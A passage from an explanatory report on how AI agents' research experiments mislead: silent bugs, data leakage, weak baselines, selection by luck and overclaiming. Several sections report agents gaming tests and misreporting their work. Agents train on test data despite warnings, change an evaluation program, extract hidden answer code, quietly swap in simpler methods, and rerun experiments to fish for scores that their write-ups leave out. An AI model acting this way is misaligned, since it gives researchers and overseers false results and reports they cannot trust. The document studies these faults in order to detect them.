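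The main clue is that the outputs match B's item by item, but it is safer to have the program count how often B ran. *AutoManifold* (2026), an agent system that designs ways to visualise data, returns a standard method's result as a last resort and records that it did so and why. *SEVerA* (2026) also measures how much difference the fallback makes. Its fallback supplied 2.1% to 21.6% of the final outputs on five benchmarks. On the benchmark with the highest share, excluding those cases cut the system's lead over the best competitor from 13.2 points to 9.7.

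### Silent bugs in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch

Even a researcher who writes perfect code depends on libraries written by other people. Tambon and colleagues examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a toolkit for building models on top of Google's TensorFlow library. They found 77 reproducible bugs that raised no error and that developers had fixed. They then asked 103 developers about each type of bug.

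| Effect of the bug | Bugs found | Developers who had met it | Developers who rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 (30%) | 45% | 55% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 (21%) | 48% | 69% |
| Wrong message on screen | 15 (19%) | 34% | 21% |
| Model changes on saving or reloading | 10 (13%) | 47% | 75% |
| Wrong output shape | 6 (8%) | 51% | 45% |
| Slow running or heavy memory use | 4 (5%) | 55% | 58% |
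| Wrong model structure | 3 (4%) | 28% | 53% |

About 73% of the developers considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that cause errors or make a program hang. The researchers e-mailed more than 4,000 addresses and posted on Reddit, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The count of 77 is certainly too low, because people can't report bugs they don't notice.

Language models are now finding some of the bugs that people missed. A tool built by Zhang and colleagues starts from an old bug report and extracts the situation that triggered the bug and a way to tell that the output was wrong. It then writes a similar test for other functions that do a similar job. In PyTorch, the tool found 31 silent bugs that nobody had reported, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. A common automated test, which compares results from two kinds of processor,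 would have missed 96% of the 31.

*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with those that software maintainers fix. Maintainers mostly fixed visible failures and behaviour that contradicted the documentation, while agents were more likely to find logical errors with subtly wrong effects. A panel of language models judged 85% of the agents' findings valid. If the panel was right, this is evidence against premise 5, because machines are already good at finding a kind of bug that people tend not to fix.

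### What changes when an agent writes the code

An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. This removes crashes efficiently, but a silent bug produces no error message. The agent may look for a mistake when a score is disappointing, but it seldom does when the score is good. Suppose 100 bugs lower a new method's score and another 100 raise it, and the agent finds 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. That leaves 20 bugs that lower the score and 90 that raise it. Human researchers have the same bias, but agents can go through many more rounds without anyone watching.

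The audit by Meng and colleagues shows signs of this. In 13 papers, the main reported score differed from the score on a rerun. Nine of the differences were under 5%, small enough to be due to chance, but in all nine the paper reported the better score.

An agent can also get its code to run by attempting something easier. Trehan and Chopra (2026) call this implementation drift in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They gave four machine-learning ideas to agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan the experiments and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 to write the code. One idea was to combine a model that predicts how its surroundings will change with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training ran out of time after 1% of the steps. The agent treated the delay as a fault in the code and rewrote the program to use a simpler, well-known method, dropping the planner that was the point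 of the project.

Drift is not strictly a silent bug, because the new program does what the agent wrote it to do. It affects someone reading the results in much the same way, since the program runs and produces a real score, but for a different experiment from the one planned. Drift is easier to trace, though. The agent had announced its "new strategy" in its working record, so anyone comparing that record with the plan could have found the switch.

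Three of the four projects failed. In one, the agents kept comparing methods even though their baseline scored 95% below established results, which made the comparison meaningless. They also treated degenerate outputs, such as an error of exactly zero, as successes. Trehan and Chopra attribute some of this to agents judging results from their own summary files instead of the raw logs. The fourth project produced a paper that passed a code audit and was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to a conference for AI-written research. That project only collected a model's answers and measured how much they varied, without any training, so less could go wrong. Four projects are too few to establish how common drift is, and the models are now more than a year old.

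Newer audits suggest that drift between the described method and the code remains common, at least in some systems. Among the 96 projects that Shen and colleagues could check, the most frequent mismatch, found in ten projects, was code whose central steps differed substantially from the description. Four projects left out a method that the report described. Meng and colleagues classified 95 mismatches from 25 papers. In 49 of them, the code lacked part of the described method or replaced it with a crude fallback, and in another 37 it used a different kind of algorithm. Not all of these mismatches are drift, since one of the systems wrote its papers without access to the code's logic and invented descriptions.

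None of these figures measures how often agents' research code contains silent bugs. The nearest measurement comes from software security, where *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed silent failures in 170 of 1,030 attempts by agents to repair code, about 17%. The test-oracle problem again makes the rate hard to measure in research. *PRBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking agents to reproduce physics papers whose results are already available. The agents often understood the method and wrote structurally complete programs, but their numerical results were wrong.

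## Data leakage and unfair comparisons

An experiment can mislead even if its code has no bugs and every number in the report comes from the right run. The model may have used information in the test that it won't have in use, or the comparison with the method it beat may have been unfair.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data, or information that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model, or the people or agents tuning it. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage statistically as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship doesn't hold in the population the scientific claim is about, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

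### Four forms of leakage

The simplest form of data leakage is overlap between the training and test data. Suppose the new method in the running example is no better than its baseline, but its training data include 66 of the 1,000 test questions with their answers. The model gets those 66 right and 62% of the other 934, or about 579, for the reported total of 645.

Training and test data can overlap even when no sample appears in both. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that trained and tested a model on tissue samples from the same patients, although its claim was about new patients. A model can do well on such a test by recognising the patient. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all of a patient's samples in either the training set or the test set.

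Some overlap between training and test data exists before the experiment begins. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public language models by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of a well-known coding test. It had the highest average of the four across 20 tests (85.2) but the lowest (68.6) once the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. That correction is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. Still, an agent that builds on such a model inherits the leak, however carefully it splits its own data.

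Leakage can also come from preprocessing the whole dataset before splitting it. Suppose a researcher has records of 900 healthy people and 100 with a rare disease. To balance the groups, she adds eight copies of each ill person's record, then sets aside a random fifth of all the records for testing. Each ill person's record in the test data has eight duplicates, and the chance that none of them landed in the training data is about 0.2⁸, or 1 in 390,000. A program that merely memorises records would detect almost every ill person in this test but could not detect the disease in new patients. She should have split the data first and copied records only within the training data.

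In other cases, one of the model's inputs reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. If 300 of 1,000 patients have the condition, 270 of them take the drugs, and nobody else does, a rule based only on the drugs is right for 970 patients, or 97%. But it misses every undiagnosed case, because those patients don't take the drugs yet. Recognising this kind of leak takes medical knowledge more than programming skill. Agents that build hospital risk models are prone to it. In *LeakBench* (2026), score optimisation repeatedly favoured information that would not exist at the time of prediction.

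An agent can also leak test information by using test scores to choose among methods, even if the model never sees the test data. On 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score of 62% up or down by about 1.5 points. If an agent tries twelve variants that make no difference, and the chance errors in their scores are independent, the best will score about 64.5% on average. If the agent instead chose by validation score and tested only the winner, the expected test score would be 62%.

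The full taxonomy in Kapoor and Narayanan has eight types of leakage. One is using a test set that doesn't represent the population of interest. For example, leaving borderline cases out of the test set for a model that diagnoses autism removes the people who are hardest to diagnose.

### Leakage across the sciences

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had adopted machine learning. The reviews had found errors in 294 papers, and leakage was a problem in every field. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The share of affected papers varies between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging.

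The list counts only known cases, so it can't give a rate for science as a whole. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. Most of the reviews also checked only the papers' text, and many leaks can't be seen there. On the other hand, people may be more likely to review a literature they already distrust.

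Kapoor and Narayanan also tested whether one field's claims held after leaks were corrected. They found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, so each set influenced the other. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

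### Two AI scientist systems on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for similar faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task for the systems to work on, because the language models inside them might have memorised the answers to a familiar dataset. Each item in the task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether to accept it. Inventing the task also let them control its difficulty and define equally valid metrics.

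They tested for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking data, misusing metrics and selecting results by test score. They use "data leakage" more narrowly than the definition above, because they treat selection by test score as a separate pitfall.

Researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to catch systems peeking at the test data. Nobody can predict random flips, so a system that doesn't peek should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 peeked in its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four runs. It had tested its methods on a subset of the data or on data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs.

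Luo and colleagues offered each system two versions of accuracy and arranged the flipped labels so that one metric looked better. A system that chose metrics to flatter its results would have reported the better-looking one. Instead, the order of the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory, which reported only the shape-based metric in all 20 runs that listed it first. The AI Scientist v2 often substituted its own metrics. Luo and colleagues found that both systems made arbitrary choices, with no deliberate misuse.

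Agent Laboratory also chose benchmarks arbitrarily, picking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, it made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

The clearest fault was choosing experiments by their test scores. Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose from sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices.

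| System | Chose the best candidate on training and validation: before reversal | After reversal | Chose the worst candidate on training and validation: before reversal | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

In both systems, the component that selects experiments can see the test scores, which builds the problem of the twelve useless variants into the software. Hiding the scores from that component would be a simple fix.

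Luo and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and gave them to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For data leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

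This is direct evidence for premise 3, that errors do not show in the written report, although the auditor was a language model and people might do better. The 74% is less impressive than it sounds because the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones. The researchers also had to insert some flaws by hand, such as putting the test data into the training data, and real leaks may be subtler.

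Both systems are now old. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Some newer systems have safeguards. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used separate audit agents to prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden downloads.

### Agents that train on the test

Newer agents are more capable but have not always been more careful. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted leaks in small prediction tasks and gave the tasks to seven agents from early 2026. In one task, the same entities (users or devices, say) appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up an entity's past values instead of predicting new ones. Agents exploited this leak in 82.5% of runs. In another, the test items had near-copies in the training data, which agents exploited in 72.5% of runs. The overall rate was lower, at 57%, because agents seldom cheated on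 a third task that contained only random noise.

In half of the runs, the agents were simply instructed to improve the score, so they arguably did as they were told. In the other half, the instructions warned against exactly these shortcuts, yet the rate fell only from 60% to 54%.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, observed agents training on real test questions. Each agent had ten hours and one processor to improve a small language model's score on a particular test. It was allowed to search the internet but not to train on the test data. A language model then audited each run's code and data and raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

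Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 once copied coding problems and changed the names of their functions, which would defeat a simple search for duplicates. Other cases look more like honest errors. The public copy of one test has a subset named "train" that contains the test data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. A checker has to compare the examples themselves to catch that mistake, because the subset's name is wrong.

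The evidence that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat is thin. Rank and colleagues suggest this link because Opus 4.6 also had the highest average score, 23.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), some runs of a newer agent, Claude Fable 5, on similar tasks still involved contaminated data or changes to the official evaluation program. The paper describes six runs, which are too few to estimate a rate. Agents have also become much better at doing the task legitimately. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.533 and 0.530 on post-training, close to the human baseline of 0.539. As high scores become normal, they will be less useful as a sign of contamination.

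Whether agents cheat seems to depend partly on whether they have the opportunity. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which 18 models, including Fable 5, tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents had no internet access and couldn't alter the program that verified their records. An automated monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

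### Weak baselines

Even without data leakage, a new method can score higher because the baseline was weak. The researcher may have tuned the new method for days and left the baseline on its default settings. She may have given the new method more computing time or more data, or picked a baseline that specialists stopped using years ago.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how often this happens in research on the equations that describe moving fluids. Standard programs solve these equations on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Many researchers have trained models to produce approximate answers faster.

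Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1%, and one second on a coarse grid, with an error of 2%. A model that takes two seconds and also has an error of 2% is 50 times faster than the fine-grid version. At equal accuracy, though, it is half as fast as the standard program. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a fair comparison to meet two conditions:

- The two methods have equal accuracy or equal running time.
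- The baseline is an efficient method for that particular equation.

They found 82 articles that compared speed, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning was faster. Of those, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules. The pair then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and machine learning was slower in seven. In one case, a claimed 12-fold speed-up became a slowdown of at least 35-fold. In another, a thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold, which would still be useful.

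The ten articles were mostly highly cited ones on simpler problems, not a random sample, and the whole review covers one specialised field up to April 2023. But two of its findings are useful to people checking experiments in other fields. Articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large improvement is a reason to check the baseline more carefully. Even people with years of experience with these equations find it hard to predict which standard method will be fastest, so someone who knows only machine learning may not recognise a weak baseline.

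A baseline's published score may also come from a looser test than the new method has to pass. In the training contest that Prime Intellect used, the baseline's score on the public leaderboard was 3,250 training steps. Prime Intellect required the average of eight runs to beat the target by a margin, which guards against lucky results. Under that rule the baseline needed 3,290 steps, and the agents started from there. The 40-step difference matters little for Fable 5, which got down to 2,726. But GPT-5.5's best result was 3,234, which is 56 steps better than the remeasured baseline and only 16 better than the published one.

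### Questions to ask of any comparison

A colleague who doubts the rise from 62.0% to 64.5% can work out how large each fault would have to be to explain it. She might ask:

- **Are any test questions, or close variants, in the training data?** About 66 memorised questions would be enough. She can remove any matches from the test and rescore both methods on the rest.
- **Did the agent split the data before doing anything else to them?** She reads the code in the order in which it runs and looks for steps before the split that copy, fill in or select data.
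- **Would every input be available in real use?** If the new method also reads a worked explanation stored with each question, she deletes the explanations and tests it again.
- **Did both methods answer the same 1,000 questions?** A score of 64.5% could also be 258 correct answers out of a convenient 400.
- **How many variants did the agent score on the test data?** Twelve useless ones could produce the gain. She counts them in the logs, and if there were many, she tests the chosen method once on fresh questions.
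- **Did the baseline get as much tuning, data and computing time?** If the agent tried twelve settings for the new method and one for the baseline, she tries eleven more for the baseline and picks the best by validation score. If the baseline then reaches 64.5% on the test, tuning explains the gain.
- **Is this the strongest available baseline, and do other people also get 62.0% with it?** If an existing method already reaches 66% at the same cost, the improvement may be real but of little use.

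## Chance, repeated runs and overclaimed conclusions

A fair comparison can still show a gain that came from luck. The 1,000 test questions are a sample of the questions that interest the researcher, and another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. Training results also vary with the random seed. A checker needs to know how large a difference chance could produce and how many attempts the agent made to find a gain.

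### How far chance can move a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a method with accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.5 percentage points for both 62.0% and 64.5%. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.620 × 0.380/1,000 + 0.645 × 0.355/1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The gain of 2.5 points is only 1.2 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. This probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, which requires a gap of about two standard errors.

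This calculation treats the two methods as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have hurt both, and much of that luck cancels out. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using only the questions on which the methods disagree. Suppose there are 151 of these, with the new method right on 88 and the baseline right on 63. The standard error of the difference is then

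√(88 + 63 − 25²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.

The same gain is now about two standard errors, with a borderline p-value of 4%. An exact version of the test gives just over 5%, which is the probability that 151 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 88 to 63.

The paired standard error depends heavily on how many questions the two methods disagree on. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the methods would disagree on about 465 questions and the paired standard error would be 2.2 points again. If the new method correctly answered every question the baseline did plus 25 more, it would be 0.5 points. A colleague can count the disagreements from the output files, but not from a report that gives only two percentages. For readers without the files, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the paired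 standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one score. Here that is 1.5 points, which makes the gain 1.6 standard errors. This rule of thumb tends to overstate the standard error for two versions of the same model, because they usually disagree less.

On a small test, even a large gap between two models can be due to chance. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. If the researcher also averages many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging helps because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, but it can't remove the chance involved in selecting the test's questions. Some researchers rerun a model on the same questions and report only the spread of its scores,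 which leaves out this second source of chance.

Both calculations for the 2.5-point gain also assume that the questions are independent. If the test has 100 passages with ten questions each, a model that misunderstands one passage can get all ten of its questions wrong, so the standard error should be larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true paired standard error would be between 2.0 and 3.1 points, and the gain would again be unremarkable.

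### The best of ten identical runs

Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, because a new seed produces a different model. If accuracy typically varies by 1 point when only the seed changes, the difference between one run of each method varies by about 1.4 points from the seeds alone. The paired test above can therefore show that one trained model beats another, but not that one training method beats the other.

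The agent may also have picked its best run. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, use a standard formula for the expected best of J equally good attempts:

μ + s · c_J,

where μ is their true average, s is the typical variation between them and c_J grows with the number of attempts. If the scores follow a bell curve, c_J is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With s at 1 point, the best of ten identical runs gains about 1.5 points by luck. A useless method would be expected to score 63.5% instead of 62.0%, and with a hundred runs it would reach 64.5%. The formula covers only the luck of selection, so it leaves out both the choice of questions and any advantage from better tuning. To use it, a checker needs the number of runs and the variation between them, neither of which appears in a report with a single score.

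The simplest remedy is to run both methods with several seeds and compare the averages. Using five seeds for each method would cut the 1.4 points to about 0.6. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that automatically measures the variation between seeds before crediting any gain, then reruns the agent's best result with new seeds. The gain counts only if the result is at least two noise units above the baseline and the design meets its safety limit on every seed.

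Variation between seeds can be far larger than 1 point. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), five runs that trained a model to click the right place on a screen had success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. An earlier claim that the method had reached a limit was based on a single run near zero, which was just unlucky. With this much variation, a true gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss in 33% to 44% of comparisons between single runs.

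Rerunning a program with new seeds doesn't reveal every kind of luck. Ning and colleagues had agents write several programs for the same idea, kept the best one and tested it on fresh data. They did this with two kinds of agent on 18 tasks. The selected programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points for one kind of agent and 0.80 for the other, but new programs written for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35. Between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds, so reseeding would often have made the results look reliable. Most of the advantage came from a few tasks, and on the typical task it was about 0.03 points. The selected program is still the right choice for a user who wants the best one, but a researcher testing whether the idea works needs the average over new programs.

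Reporting the best run can be sensible when the aim is to discover something. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent found a useful new way to state a training objective in only two of four runs. A scientist can test that discovery directly, so the two failed runs don't make it less useful, though they do matter to someone deciding how reliable the agent is.

Luck can also accumulate when an agent works in a loop and keeps each change that improves the score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that a change accepted by mistake becomes the starting point for later ones. Its inflated score may then hide real improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that the changes that worked in autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, included changes to the random seed. As a safeguard, the system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't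 Drift* (2026) records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that nobody can alter afterwards.

### How many positive findings are true?

Agents usually test many ideas as well as repeating runs of one. If a method does nothing, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding an effect. With 20 independent tests of useless methods, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which lowers the overall chance to just under 5%. To apply this correction, the checker must know how many tests the agent ran.

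The share of positive findings that are true also depends on how many of the ideas were good to begin with and on the power of the tests, meaning the chance that a test detects a real effect. If a fraction π of the ideas work, the share is

(π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05).

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used this kind of calculation in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. The table applies it to 1,000 ideas, assuming that repeated tests are independent.

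| How the agent tests 1,000 ideas | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ideas work; one test each with 80% power | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10% work; one test each with 30% power | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 2% work; one test each with 80% power | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% work; ten tests each with 80% power, only the best reported | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| 10% work; a positive counts only if a second test confirms it | 64 | 2 | 97% |

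When an experiment took a month, a researcher had reason to test only her most promising ideas. An agent can test hundreds of weaker ones, as in the third row, and try each of them repeatedly, as in the fourth. When experiments are this easy to run, false positives become more common and a smaller share of positive results are true. If the agent reports every run, a reader can count the attempts and adjust. If it doesn't, the reader cannot tell 361 useless methods from 100 good ones. Easy experiments can also help, as the last row shows, because confirming a result takes as little effort as finding it did.

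Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of runs reported a significant result, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. An agent that simply ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. The request invited this behaviour, but a busy researcher might type something similar.

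Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had already looked at the data when they chose which tests to include. Choosing the analysis before seeing the data, as drug trials do, would avoid this, but the agents would lose the flexibility that makes them useful.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose another remedy, which takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. They draw many smaller samples from the original data and run the agent's chosen test on each. They then replay the agent on some samples where that test looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and on others where it looks less so. If the agent picks the same analysis with frequency a₁ in the first group and a₀ in the second, the original p-value p becomes

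p · a₁ / (p · a₁ + (1 − p) · a₀).

Suppose the original p-value is 3%, and the agent picks the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples but only 25% of the others. The corrected p-value is about 7%, so the result is no longer significant. If the agent picks it equally often in both groups, the p-value stays at 3%.

In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate back to nearly 5%. On data from a famous minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's claim that it did not search for significance is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

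The method requires many agent runs and works poorly with an open-ended prompt such as "find me something interesting", because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. It also doesn't account for bugs, misreported analyses or selection by the human user, such as rewriting the prompt after a disappointing result.

### InnovationEval: fishing for a better score

InnovationEval, Owen and Bye's test of whether agents can invent a training technique, is a clear example of agents benefiting from chance in a realistic project. The agents had to beat a strong baseline, and the human technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised AI processor for 125 days.

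Both agents struggled to make progress, then repeated near-identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Their working records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but they excluded the gains.

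Fable 5's technique turned out not to improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

The write-ups revealed little of this. Fable 5's mentioned its reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described the mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. A checker could have found the reruns by listing every run in the logs and looking for groups with nearly the same settings, but would have needed knowledge of the field to recognise the borrowed ideas.

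Newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but they also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial version of SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty.

The 15% comes from a single task and a single human paper, so it is a rough guide to what agents can do. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because SDPO is a selected success. Many human teams try to invent training techniques, and the failures seldom become papers. The evidence about reporting doesn't depend on this comparison.

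### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion stronger or broader than the evidence supports. It can happen even when every number is right and the agent reports every run.

One common overclaim is to treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In the unpaired calculation, the gain from 62.0% to 64.5% is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gains compatible with the data, runs from −1.7 to 6.7 points. The method might do nothing, or it might raise the score by several points. To claim that it makes no difference, a researcher should first decide what difference would be too small to matter, say 1 point either way, and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. If the methods disagree on 15% of questions, this takes nearly 6,000 questions, even if their scores are equal.

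Another way to overclaim is to state a narrow result as a general law. For example, "this method raised one model's accuracy on these 1,000 questions" becomes "this method improves reasoning". The broader claim needs evidence from other models and other kinds of test, not just more seeds or more questions of the same kind. Ning and colleagues, by contrast, state that their evidence on new programs covers one family of AI models, four families of ideas and one type of prediction task.

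A report may also credit the gain to a mechanism that nobody tested. Suppose the new training method adds a memory component and also trains for longer. The score may rise because of the extra training, while the agent's report credits the memory component. The InnovationEval write-ups had this fault. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by contrast, acknowledges that it is unclear which parts of the agents produced by its system improve performance and which are unused leftovers.

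An agent's conclusion can change even when its estimates barely do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the one that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of one agent's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the range of chance, but its overall conclusion flipped. The other agent changed its conclusion less often but made more use of a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant, which nearly doubles the chance of a false positive. Someone checking these reports should read the results and write her own conclusion before looking at the agent's.

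### When the scoring rule decides the answer

A conclusion can also depend on a scoring choice that no standard error accounts for. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

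| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

Each rule is defensible, but each has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits work that the model didn't do. Leaving those attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that provide the most evidence about a long time horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

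METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Quoting only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would be accurate but incomplete, because the interval covers only chance variation under one rule, and changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

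Less dramatic scoring choices can also change a ranking. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight tests of AI agents. On one of them, ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. A reader who saw only the pass/fail results might conclude the agents were equally good. A checker can test for this by rescoring the saved outputs under another reasonable rule.

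### Should claims first survive attempts to refute them?

Agents can reanalyse a fixed dataset quickly, and each new analysis tends to add another plausible story, whereas each failed test of agent-written software rules out a faulty program. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) therefore proposes that a result based on an agent's help, without a new experiment, should count as finished only when each claim comes with the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use agents to attack its main claim. Researchers could once object that such attempts took too long, but if an agent can produce an analysis quickly, it can attack one just as quickly.

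To demonstrate the problem, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B had to find no link. Both succeeded:

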